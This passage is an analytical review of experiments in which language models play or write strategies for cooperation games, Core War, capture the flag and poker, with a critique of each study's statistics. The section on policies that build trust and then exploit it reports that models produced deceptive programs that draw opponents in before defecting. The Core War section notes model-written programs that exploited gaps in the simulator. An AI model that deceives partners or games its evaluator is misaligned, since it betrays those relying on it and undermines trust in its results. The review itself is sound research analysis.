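Players can also pass on strategies in plain language. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donor game, in which one player can give something up so that another receives more. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) shows that this becomes a prisoner's dilemma when two players decide at the same time whether to give up c so that the other gets b, and b is greater than c. Each earns b − c if both give and 0 if neither does. If only one gives, that player loses c and the other gains b.

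In this experiment no two agents met twice, so the player an agent helped could not repay it. Cooperation had to rest on reputation, with agents giving to those who had given to others. A donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. Without the extra steps, a donor could not tell whether a recipient who gave nothing had refused a generous player or a stingy one.

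Each run had twelve agents, all using the same model. They started with 10 units each and played twelve rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. Recipients received double what donors gave up. The six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents saw the survivors' strategies and scores, and modified those strategies to write their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

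Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no clear trend, and resources declined in all five GPT-4o runs. In their conference abstract, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plot average final resources on axes that reach 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

Resources compound, so these numbers differ more than the behaviour does. The table shows the average final resources if every donor always gave the same share.

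| Share given in every round | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 90% | about 13,000 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Runs of the same model also differed widely. Claude's populations developed cooperation in three of the five runs. Donors in the first generation of those runs gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum of initial generosity to develop cooperation. The results fit this explanation, but even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the three most generous populations were the three that succeeded.

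The experiment also doesn't show that selection caused the rise in donations. Survivors were more generous than the eliminated agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run. But Claude's new agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. If a model tends to make advice more generous when rewriting it, donations could rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes recognise this possibility and propose testing new agents against a fixed population. A control without selection would also help.

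The advice grew more complicated over the generations, especially with Claude, but some of the added rules had no effect. One strategy from the tenth generation calls for higher donations in the final 14% of rounds, although the agents don't know how long the game lasts. Because new agents copy and extend whole strategies, a useless rule can survive alongside useful ones.

In another version, donors could spend resources to take away twice as much from a recipient. With this option, Claude's populations did somewhat better and Gemini's did much worse. Gemini's agents used it in 14.29% of encounters and Claude's in 0.06%. Claude's share is at most about four of the 7,200 encounters in its five runs, so punishment itself can hardly explain the improvement. The possibility of punishment may have deterred misers, or the five runs may have gone better by chance.

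Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not alter the overall pattern. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and did not grow among Gemini agents, which suggests that the longer history mattered.

Later work has added other ways to build a reputation, such as public gossip among self-interested agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026). The 2024 ranking of companies, however, is a poor guide to newer models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models that chose their moves directly in 38 games. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Size matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The games had no selection or inherited advice,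 so they don't show how populations of these models would develop over ten generations.

### Models that choose every move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play live against ten classic strategies. Most of their tournaments started with 24 players: two copies of each classic strategy, two of an OpenAI model and two of a Gemini model. The players met in a round robin, the population changed according to the scores, and the process repeated for five phases.

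After each round, a match ended with a fixed probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, so matches lasted 10, 4 or 1.33 rounds on average, ignoring a 30-round limit. Steady cooperation is the best reply to Tit for Tat when the chance of ending is below one third, so a player facing reciprocators should cooperate at 10% and 25% and defect at 75%.

The number of copies of each type in the next phase was

current number × (the type's average score per move / mean score of all types)²

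rounded to a whole number, with adjustments to keep the population size constant. The table gives each model's cooperation rate over the whole tournament and the number of players in the fifth phase. The older models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones are GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Tournament | Gemini cooperation | OpenAI cooperation | Gemini players | OpenAI players | Largest group |
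|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63% | 81% | 2 | 2 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6) |
| Older models, 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 | 2 | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Newer models, 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer models, 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 | None (all 2) |
| Newer models, 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer models, 10%, random player added each phase | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat (4 each) |
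| Three companies' models, 10% | 93% | 96% | 6 | 3 | Gemini and Bayesian (6 each) |

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after 0 or 1. The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply to the likeliest one. The last tournament had only 20 players, including four copies of Claude 3 Haiku, which grew to five. (The text of the paper disagrees with its own tables in two places. It gives Gemini four players instead of three in the tournament with added random players, and describes a decline of the older OpenAI model at 25% that the table doesn't show.)

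The clearest result comes from the tournament with a 75% chance of ending. Gemini defected almost every time and spread, while GPT-4o Mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase. The only other survivors were eight copies of Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens with defection and then copies its opponent. Gemini succeeded by outscoring its rivals, but such a population scores little more than 1 point per move, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

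The populations hardly changed at the 25% setting, so Payne and Alloui-Cros call it an equilibrium "sweet spot", but rounding is a simpler explanation. Apart from the adjustments to the total, a type with two players stays at two unless its score is at least 12% above the mean or more than 13% below it. Smaller advantages are rounded away at every update, so they can't accumulate as they would in a large population. The newer models' tournament at 25% therefore shows only that no type was far from the average.

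Each tournament also ran only once, so differences of one or two players are weak evidence. By contrast, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) repeated each pairing of a model with a classic strategy 20 times.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each company's model as having its own strategic fingerprint, based on how often it cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. In the tournament with three companies' models, Claude cooperated 63% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, GPT-4o Mini 47% and Gemini 9%. The OpenAI model also had a higher rate than the Gemini model in the other tournaments with newer models, but the rates themselves changed. In matches against mostly classic strategies, with the same 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o Mini cooperated after being exploited only 16% of the time and Gemini 3%, so the fingerprint depends partly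 on the opponents. Affonso's rates for the same two models, 50.3% and 28.5%, are also far below the 88% and 85% in the table.

The models also wrote a short rationale for every move, 31,949 in all. Two language models labeled a sample of about 10% for references to the length of the game and to the opponent's strategy. Among the rationales on which their labels agreed, 70% of Gemini's and 58% of those by OpenAI's model mentioned the length of the game, though another table in the paper gives 95% and 76%.

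Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationales are part of how the models decide, because their content varies with the moves. Gemini, for example, wrongly calculated that a match with a 75% chance of ending would last four rounds, and cooperated. The error fits their argument, but a model already inclined to cooperate might also produce a calculation that justifies cooperating. OpenAI's model correctly stated the 75% chance of ending and then cooperated to build trust, so a fact mentioned in a rationale may not affect the move. Researchers could test whether rationales affect moves by editing the rationale before the model chooses and seeing whether the move changes.

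### Code, advice or the model itself

The three experiments select different things, although all of them involve strategies.

| Experiment | What selection favours | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source games | An objective in the prompt | Which individual program is best |
| Donor game | Agents with written advice | Whether the advice or the model's reading of it matters more |
| Live tournaments | A model with a fixed prompt | How well the model's written programs would do |

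The open-source experiment is the closest to the earlier work on written strategies. Its payoffs come from programs, but the replicator equation changes only the shares of the three objectives and never copies a successful program. The experiment therefore measures the average quality of the programs written for each objective, as the Moran experiments did for each attitude. Selection on code itself would require giving each program its own fitness and copying it accordingly.

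In the donor game, written advice passes from one generation to the next. Unlike a program, this advice is not a complete strategy, because the model still has to decide what "a moderate amount" means in each round. Giving Claude's tenth-generation advice to GPT-4o agents would show how much of the cooperation comes from the text. If they cooperated too, written advice could transfer between models; otherwise, Claude's interpretation of the advice would matter more than the text.

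The live tournaments provide the least evidence about written strategies. Their survivors are models, and a company can change a model's behaviour with its next release, whereas a saved program stays the same. Live play also allows errors that a program would avoid. In one match, an OpenAI model's stated reason for cooperating was that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had defected in the previous round. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that such errors were rare. However, a live player can also revise its approach during a match. Entering each model alongside a program it had written for the same tournament would show which of these differences matters more.

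## Rewriting strategies against an archive of past opponents

A rewriting loop keeps or discards each new program according to its score. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not do this in the open-source games, where Kimi K2 wrote a new program before every match. The main risk of such a loop is that the final program beats the opponents used for selection and loses to all others.

### The rewriting loop

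In pseudocode, a typical loop looks like this:

```
candidates = a few starting strategies
archive    = a few starting opponents

repeat many times:
    parent = pick a candidate, usually one with a high score
    child  = ask the model to rewrite parent
    if child does not run:
        repair it, or discard it and start again
    score  = average result of child against the archive
    if score is high enough:
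        add child to candidates
    else:
        discard child
    if child is the new champion:
        add a copy of child to archive

test the last champion on held-out opponents
```

The loop keeps a set of candidate programs that the model may rewrite next and an archive of opponents that every new program must face. A champion usually joins both. The held-out opponents must stay outside the loop, because they become training opponents once results against them influence which programs survive.

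Systems differ in how well a program must score to join the archive. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a system for multiplayer games, the model keeps rewriting a program until the program wins more than 60% of its games against a shared pool, and the program then joins that pool. Later rewriting starts from the three programs with the highest Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength from chess.

A program can easily pass a fixed win-rate threshold by luck if the test is short. Suppose it must win more than 60% of 20 games. A program whose true win rate is 50% will win 13 or more, and so pass, in 13% of tests. After ten rewrites that bring no improvement, there is a 76% chance that at least one has passed, and the archive fills with programs that are no better than the old ones.

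### Why the newest opponent is not enough

The simplest loop would test each new program only against the current champion. In rock-paper-scissors, if the champion always plays rock, a program that always plays paper beats it and becomes champion. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. After three replacements, the champion is back to always playing rock, even though each new champion beat its predecessor in every game.

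Suppose one rewrite produces an all-rounder that wins 60% of its games against each of the three. The table gives each program's score as a percentage, counting a draw as half a win.

| New program | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Paper | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Scissors | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All-rounder | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

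If rock is the only opponent, paper scores 100 and the all-rounder scores 60, so the loop keeps paper. If the archive holds rock, paper and scissors, each of these specialists averages 50, so the loop keeps the all-rounder.

The archive helps only if some possible program does well against a wide range of opponents. If the only possible programs are rock, paper and scissors, a loop that archives one champion per round keeps cycling through them, though each champion lasts longer as the archive grows.

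In the prisoner's dilemma, testing rewrites only against the newest champion can also stop the loop. Once that champion is Always Defect, no rewrite can average more than 1 point a round against it, and Always Defect already earns that against a copy of itself. If an archive still contains Tit for Tat, a cooperative rewrite can earn 3 points a round against that opponent.

### Evolving programs for Core War

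*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) applied the loop to Core War, a programming game from 1984. Short assembly programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing instructions. Nothing separates code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code, for example with the instruction DAT, which ends any process that executes it. A warrior with no processes left is eliminated. Some warriors scatter DATs across the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for their opponent before attacking.

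A battle between N warriors is worth N points, split equally across up to 80,000 time steps. The warriors still alive at each step share that step's points equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, the survivor ends with 1.5 points and the loser with 0.5. A warrior therefore gains by staying alive and by killing the others early.

Each run starts with one warrior. In every round, the search looks for a new warrior that scores well in a battle with earlier champions, all in memory at once. The best one joins the archive and never changes again. Kumar and colleagues varied the number of earlier champions in the battle (K) from 1 to 10. They started 96 runs, each from a different human-written warrior. The runs with K = 10 left 1,920 search grids, or 20 rounds per run if each round left one grid.

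The search inside each round uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts warriors into a grid by how many parallel threads they start and how much of the memory they touch. Each cell holds at most one warrior. The search picks a warrior from the grid at random, has GPT-4.1 mini modify it, and runs the result against the archived champions. The new warrior enters the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a warrior that scored lower.

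A warrior with many threads therefore never has to outscore a single-threaded one to survive, and weak but unusual programs remain available for rewriting. When Kumar and colleagues merged all the cells into one, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. Variety is only a means to finding robust warriors here. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that self-play of this kind aims for the most robust solution, while other systems keep archives to collect many different ways of winning.

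GPT-4.1 mini received the parent program and a manual for the assembly language, but no information about how the parent's battles had gone. In preliminary tests, larger models did not do significantly better.

### Results against human-written warriors

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, each with a fixed opponent. They ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human-written warriors.

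| Warriors | Result against the 294 human warriors |
|---|---|
| One warrior, written without any search | Beats 1.7% on average |
| Best of eight such warriors for each opponent | Beat 22.1% between them |
| All the evolved specialists | Beat 89.1% between them, and beat or tie 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist | Beats or ties 27.9% on average |

The 96.3% measures performance against training opponents, since each of the 294 had a search dedicated to beating it. The 27.9% is close to a held-out result, because each specialist had trained against only one of the 294. Each search had mostly found a way to beat one particular program.

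In the runs with several rounds, Kumar and colleagues sought warriors with broader ability. Each round has different opponents, so a champion's score within its own round can't show whether it has improved on earlier champions. They therefore measured each champion's "generality", the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beats or ties in one-on-one battles. Average generality rose over the rounds at every setting of K. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human warriors and tied another 4%, but Kumar and colleagues chose it as an example of a strong warrior, so its results are little guide to the average.

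The paper doesn't state whether the 96 starting warriors are also among the 317. Any overlap would hardly affect the result, because each run contains only one human warrior, so at least 316 of the 317 would be new to it.

The archive clearly reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Going from K = 1 to K = 10 cut the number of such groups by 77%. The evidence that the archive made the warriors more general is weaker, because generality also rose when the only opponent was the latest champion. In those runs, all the earlier champions were still available for rewriting at the start of each round, so their abilities could survive. More search may also explain some of the rise. The single-opponent runs stopped after one round, so it is unknown how general their warriors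 would have become with 20 times as much search.

Kumar and colleagues do not report the cost of their experiment, but its single-round runs alone took 294,000 iterations. Measuring one warrior's generality takes 317 battles, each averaged over 20 simulations, or 6,340 simulations. Predicting generality from a warrior's code, without running battles, might avoid some of these simulations. Kumar and colleagues turned each warrior's code into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and fitted a linear model to it. The model explained 46% of the variation in generality. They also had to patch the simulator because some model-written programs exploited cases it was not built for, such as numbers that grow exponentially.

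### Separate runs converge in behaviour but not in code

Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its scores against the 317 human warriors. The differences in behaviour between the 96 runs shrank over the rounds, although every run had started from a different warrior. The variation in code between runs, measured with the embeddings, stayed about the same.

Behaviour also changed less and less within each run. This is partly because the archive grows, so a new champion makes up half of an archive of two but only a tenth of an archive of ten. The archive's growth does not explain why separate runs became more similar to each other. Kumar and colleagues compare that similarity to convergent evolution in biology, where insects and mammals evolved eyes independently.

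The effect is weak. It does not appear in every run and shows up only when many runs are pooled. If the fitted curve is right, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The convergence is also in results, which may hide differences in tactics. A warrior that bombs memory and one that copies itself would count as similar if they beat and lost to the same opponents. In the search grids, warriors that start many threads and touch little memory scored highest on average, presumably because an opponent has to stop every thread to kill them. Among warriors with few threads, those that spread widely through memory did better.

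GPT-4.1 mini did the rewriting in all 96 runs, so its tendencies may also have made the runs converge. Repeating the experiment with other models, each in separate runs, would show how much of the convergence comes from the game. *DEI* (2026) extends the method to several models but shares champions among them, so their searches are not independent.

The result means that someone building agents who runs the loop again gets new code, but not necessarily a player that behaves differently. Two champions may share no lines of code and still lose to the same opponents.

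### Team strategies for capture the flag

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved much longer programs, of 500 to 1,700 lines, for a maritime capture-the-flag competition. Teams of three play for ten minutes on a field of 160 by 80 metres. A player scores by taking the other team's flag and carrying it to a corner of its own side. Li and colleagues first trained players by reinforcement learning, but these did no better than handwritten strategies, so they used a language model to improve the handwritten code instead.

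The paper gives conflicting accounts of the starting point. The main text describes four handwritten strategies that beat the competition's "hard" built-in opponent in roughly 85% to 100% of games. An appendix prints a single 217-line program as the starting point for all the experiments. That program assigns one defender and two attackers, which head straight for the flag without dodging other players. The best starting program scored only 0.145 on a scale with a maximum of 1, which seems low for any of the four strategies in the main text. The total improvement is therefore hard to interpret, though comparisons between systems are still fair if all the systems began from the same code.

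For each rewrite, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash received the parent program, the rules and the parent's results against each opponent, and returned a complete new file. The loop chose at random among five instructions:

- improve the program's results;
- design a completely different algorithm;
- design a new algorithm inspired by other programs in the prompt;
- restructure the program's main components;
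- adjust constants and thresholds but keep the structure.

Every prompt also contained tactical advice, such as using two attackers and one defender, and attacking with all three players when the other team is a player short. Some of the tactics therefore came from the researchers.

To pick the parent, the loop ranks programs by

average score + c × √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of parents chosen so far, n is how often this program has been the parent, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term is a bonus for neglected programs. At any given moment, a program that has been the parent four times gets half the bonus of one that has been the parent once.

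### Three changes to the evaluation

The system, FAMOU, makes three changes to a loop with fixed opponents. One is the archive. Each new champion joins the opponents and gets a high weight, so later programs must do well against it. In the Core War runs, by contrast, a new champion's influence shrinks as the archive grows.

Another change, called weakness pressure, doubles the weight of the opponent the champion beats least often. With five equally weighted opponents, the hardest opponent's weight rises from 20% to 40% of the total, and the others fall to 15% each. If the same opponent stays the hardest, the next doubling would raise its weight to 80% and the one after that to 160%, so the rule needs a cap, but the published formula does not include one.

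The remaining change is a longer test. To save time, the loop ranks new programs on three games per opponent. In a preliminary check, these results had almost no correlation with results over 20 to 40 games (a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is unsurprising because a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 29 percentage points after three games and 11 after twenty. FAMOU therefore gives the most promising programs 20 games per opponent before it confirms a champion.

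Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two general code-evolution systems that kept the opponents fixed. They ran each combination of system and model three times, for 400 iterations each time. The final programs played 20 games against each of ten opponents, five from training and five held out. Three of the win rates against training opponents in this table were calculated from the published overall and held-out rates.

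| System | Model | Wins against training opponents | Wins against held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74% | 62% |
| FAMOU | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 53% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78% | 34% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69% | 31% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 26% |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against the training opponents but far worse against the held-out ones, so anyone who looked only at the training results would have chosen the wrong system. The held-out gap of 28 points is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck even with three runs each. With Gemini the gap is 20 points, but the runs varied so much that this is less than two standard errors.

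The held-out opponents are also handwritten strategies, and several use techniques similar to those of the training opponents, such as auctions for assigning roles. The AAMAS 2026 competition was a tougher test, with opponents from outside the researchers' own set. A program evolved with FAMOU finished first in the round robin on real hardware and third in simulation, though this was only one event.

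### What each change contributed

Li and colleagues used Gemini to test the effects of the three changes, removing them one at a time and then all together. The score in this table is weighted 70% on win rate and 30% on scoring margin over all ten opponents.

| Changes in use | Score | Difference from fixed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.432 | |
| Weakness pressure and longer tests | 0.450 | +0.018 |
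| Archive and longer tests | 0.424 | −0.008 |
| Archive and weakness pressure | 0.385 | −0.047 |
| All three | 0.521 | +0.089 |

All three changes together beat the fixed opponents, but two of the three pairs did worse than no changes. The archive and weakness pressure might do harm without longer tests because a champion chosen on three games per opponent may be a weak program that got lucky, and it then becomes an opponent that later programs must beat.

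But the results don't establish this, because each version with something removed ran only once. The three runs of the full system with Gemini had a standard deviation of 0.108, larger than any difference in the table. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the full system against the version with no changes, but that test compares results across the ten opponents and ignores variation between runs. They themselves call the results suggestive. No version added just one change to the fixed opponents, so the gain from an archive alone is unknown. FAMOU also differs from the other two systems in how it picks parents and organises its population, and these differences may account for some of its lead on held-out opponents.

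The programs acquired new tactics. One champion recalculates its players' roles at every step and steers flag carriers around enemies. Another program tries all 23 possible headings in a short simulation before it moves. Li and colleagues say the starting strategies had no lookahead of this kind, though one of the four in the main text already searched possible moves to bring the flag home.

Progress came in jumps. One run with DeepSeek rose from 0.377 to 0.617 in a single step at iteration 200, and other jumps came after iteration 300. Anyone who stopped a run after a long plateau could easily miss the best program, and comparing systems on one run each could reverse their ranking.

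The study used more than 30,000 model calls, and playing the games took most of the time, about ten hours for each full test. All three systems had the same number of iterations, but FAMOU used extra computing time on longer tests. The comparison would be fairer if the other systems had the same amount of computing time.

### Policies that build trust and then exploit it

In Core War and capture the flag, one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. When players can also gain by cooperating, a loop might find programs that cooperate well or programs that exploit cooperators. *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* reports both. Its language models write complete Python policies, study the results of a tournament and write improved versions, which then play against a hall of fame. According to the abstract, five models consistently found robust cooperative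 policies that outperformed standard reciprocity-based algorithms. The models also produced deceptive policies that disguise themselves, draw the opponent in and then collect the payoff.

The ICLR conference website lists the work with an abstract, but it also lists workshop talks, as in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), so the listing does not establish that the main conference accepted the work. The abstract does not name the game, though the comparison with reciprocity-based algorithms would fit the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

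The abstract mentions multiple random seeds but doesn't give their number or any cost. It also leaves out how often each kind of policy appeared, how the researchers decided that a policy was deceptive, and whether the cooperative policies outperformed the standard algorithms against the hall of fame or held-out opponents. Readers therefore have no numbers to check its conclusion that the effect does not depend on the model. At most, that conclusion is a claim that such policies can appear.

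The claim is plausible, because such a policy is easy to construct. Suppose an opponent cooperates as long as the other player has defected in no more than half the rounds so far. In a match of 200 rounds, a program could cooperate for the first 100 and defect for the last 100. The opponent would never retaliate, and the program would score 800 points instead of the 600 from steady cooperation. A model given the tournament results could find this strategy through ordinary improvement, without any instruction to deceive.

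Counting deceptive policies requires a definition that excludes simpler cases. When players know the length of a match, a program can gain 2 points against Tit for Tat by defecting only in the last round. This program also cooperates first and exploits later, but few people would describe it as building trust. A useful measure would record when the defections start, how much they gain, and whether the program behaves differently towards opponents that retaliate.

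Whether exploiting opponents raises a strategy's score depends heavily on what the archive contains. For example, an archive might contain Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Always Defect. A "prober" defects early on to see how its opponent responds. It then keeps defecting against Always Cooperate, which never retaliates, and against Always Defect, but cooperates with Tit for Tat, which does retaliate. The table gives points per round in a match long enough that the opening moves don't matter.

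| Program | Against Always Cooperate | Against Tit for Tat | Against Always Defect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Tit for Tat | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Prober | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |

Without Always Cooperate in the archive, the prober and Tit for Tat would both average 2 points, and in a match of ordinary length the prober would fall slightly behind because of its early defections.

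In the simulation with 225 strategies that Szabó and Fáth describe, exploiters declined once they had driven out the players they exploited. An archive keeps such players, so a naive cooperator from the first round can still reward exploitation hundreds of rewrites later, even if no current candidate could be exploited the same way. Builders who want a cooperative agent could give these opponents less weight or remove them, then test whether the finished program still exploits held-out cooperators.

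## Best responses to a mixture of opponents, and archives kept for variety

Each past opponent in an archive influences a new program according to its weight in the program's score. FAMOU set these weights by a fixed rule, while policy-space response oracles (PSRO) calculate them from the results of earlier matches. Foundation model self-play instead uses its archive to preserve variety, keeping some programs because they are unlike the others, even if they play worse.

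### Calculating the opponents' weights

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PSRO for neural networks that learn by trial and error. The method starts with one or a few strategies and repeats four steps:

1. Play all the strategies in the set against each other and enter the average results in a payoff table.
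2. Treat the table as a game in which each player picks a strategy from the set, and solve it for a Nash equilibrium. This is a pair of choices such that neither player can score more by changing only their own. The choices are often mixtures, such as one strategy 70% of the time and another 30%.
3. Search all possible strategies, not only those in the set, for a best response to the mixture.
4. Add the best response to the set.

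The loop stops when no strategy scores more against the mixture than the mixture scores against itself. The table shows the loop applied to rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

| Strategies in the set | Equilibrium | Best response | Score of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing beats the mixture | 0 |

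PSRO still has paper in its set after it adds scissors, so it ends with a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. A loop that tests only against the newest champion would go back to rock. PSRO's result is the whole mixture, and a user who deployed only scissors, the newest strategy, would lose every round to rock.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of the extra payoffs each player could get by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stays fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players always choose paper, each could gain 1 by switching to scissors, so the exploitability is 2. If both players choose each move with probability one third, the exploitability is 0.

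Changing the weights in step 2 gives other methods. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy gives the loop that chases champions again. Equal weights give fictitious play, a classic method close to testing against a plain archive. Lanctot and colleagues point out that a strategy with no weight at equilibrium drops out of training, so later responses may play badly against it. They therefore gave every strategy a small minimum weight.

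### A language model writes the best response

In the usual form of PSRO, step 3 trains a neural network, which can take millions of games and produces a player that nobody can read. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, replaces the training with a request for code. Its method, CSRO, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of the game, the required program format, and either the source code of opponents in the current mixture or model-written summaries. It then asks for a program that beats those opponents. The prompt may cover all the opponents, those above a weight threshold, or the five with the most weight.

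CSRO has three versions:

- With a single attempt, the model's first program joins the set.
- With linear refinement, the system tests the program against the mixture. If it loses on average, the model receives the score and tries again, up to ten times.
- With AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code, many rewrites run in parallel and the score against the mixture is their fitness. Each round of CSRO then contains a complete rewriting loop.

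Linear refinement sets a low bar because it stops as soon as the program no longer loses. Both test games are symmetric and zero-sum, so every strategy with weight in the equilibrium mixture scores zero against that mixture. A program that copied one of these strategies would therefore pass. In the rock-paper-scissors run above, paper would pass against paper, although scissors would score 1.

### Rock-paper-scissors and poker

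The first test was rock-paper-scissors in matches of 1,000 rounds. Random play breaks even on average against any opponent, so it can't exploit a predictable one. Hennes and colleagues ran CSRO for 20 iterations at a time, then played the final mixtures against 43 programs that had not been used in the selection, mostly from past competitions. Scores are wins minus losses per match.

| Player | Average score | Worst loss to any of the 43 | Average minus worst loss |
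|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| CSRO, refinement with code of top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, single attempt with summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| CSRO, single attempt without opponent information | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B), predicting every move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Chinchilla (70B), predicting every move | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
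| Contextual regret minimiser | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

The last two rows come from a 2023 study by another team, led by Lanctot. The regret minimiser, which learns by self-play without a language model, had a better combined score and a smaller worst loss than any version of CSRO. Hennes and colleagues stress that CSRO beat the neural version of PSRO by a wide margin, but a player that moved at random would also have beaten that version of PSRO.

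Information about opponents hardly changed the average score of the single-attempt versions, but it reduced the worst loss from 614 to 67. The model's general knowledge of the game seems to be enough to beat weak programs, and knowing the current opponents helps it avoid large losses.

AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst loss of the CSRO versions but also a low average. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak opponents lose their weight in the mixture, so a strong search spends its effort on beating strong ones. That is the drawback Lanctot and colleagues described. Its advantage over refinement in worst loss is uncertain, however. The two figures differ by 12.5, with a standard error of about 23. (The published ranges have to be standard errors, because some of the best runs lie too far from the mean for them to be standard deviations.)

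The second test was Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck, played in matches of 100 hands. One opponent played a single-hand equilibrium strategy, another always called, and the third folded whenever it could.

| Player | Against the equilibrium player | Against Always Call | Against Always Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 |
| CSRO, refinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 |
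| CSRO, single attempt | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| Equilibrium player | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 |

AlphaEvolve had the highest average over the three opponents, but its whole lead over the equilibrium player came from its matches against Always Call. No method did well against Always Fold, although raising at the first opportunity in every hand would win at least one unit a hand, or 100 a match.

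Hennes and colleagues estimate exploitability by the worst loss to a fixed set of opponents. This is only a lower bound, because an opponent written to beat a particular program might win much more. The poker estimate is especially weak, since the worst result always came against the equilibrium player, which doesn't try to exploit anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chose rock would break even on average against an equilibrium player but lose every round to one who always chose paper. AlphaEvolve's loss of 4.4 units therefore doesn't show that its poker programs are hard to exploit.

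### What a reader can learn from the code

Hennes and colleagues support their claim of readability with two complete programs. Neither is typical, because each had the highest average score of any program for its game.

The rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. Most look for patterns in past moves, and some are built on the assumption that the opponent does the same. The program weights each predictor's vote by the fifth power of that predictor's recent score, so doubling the score multiplies the influence by 32. It then plays the move that beats the winning prediction. The program averaged 238.3 against the 43 programs, which would have placed it between second and third in the competition.

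The poker program estimates its chance of winning the hand and how often the opponent folds, then picks the action with the highest expected value. If the opponent never folds and the program raises by r, the program puts in r more and the pot grows by 2r, so with a winning chance p the expected value changes by 2rp − r. The formula therefore favours a raise whenever p is above one half, although Hennes and colleagues say that the program raises only with very strong hands against such an opponent. Their claim couldn't be checked by reading the weights of a neural network.

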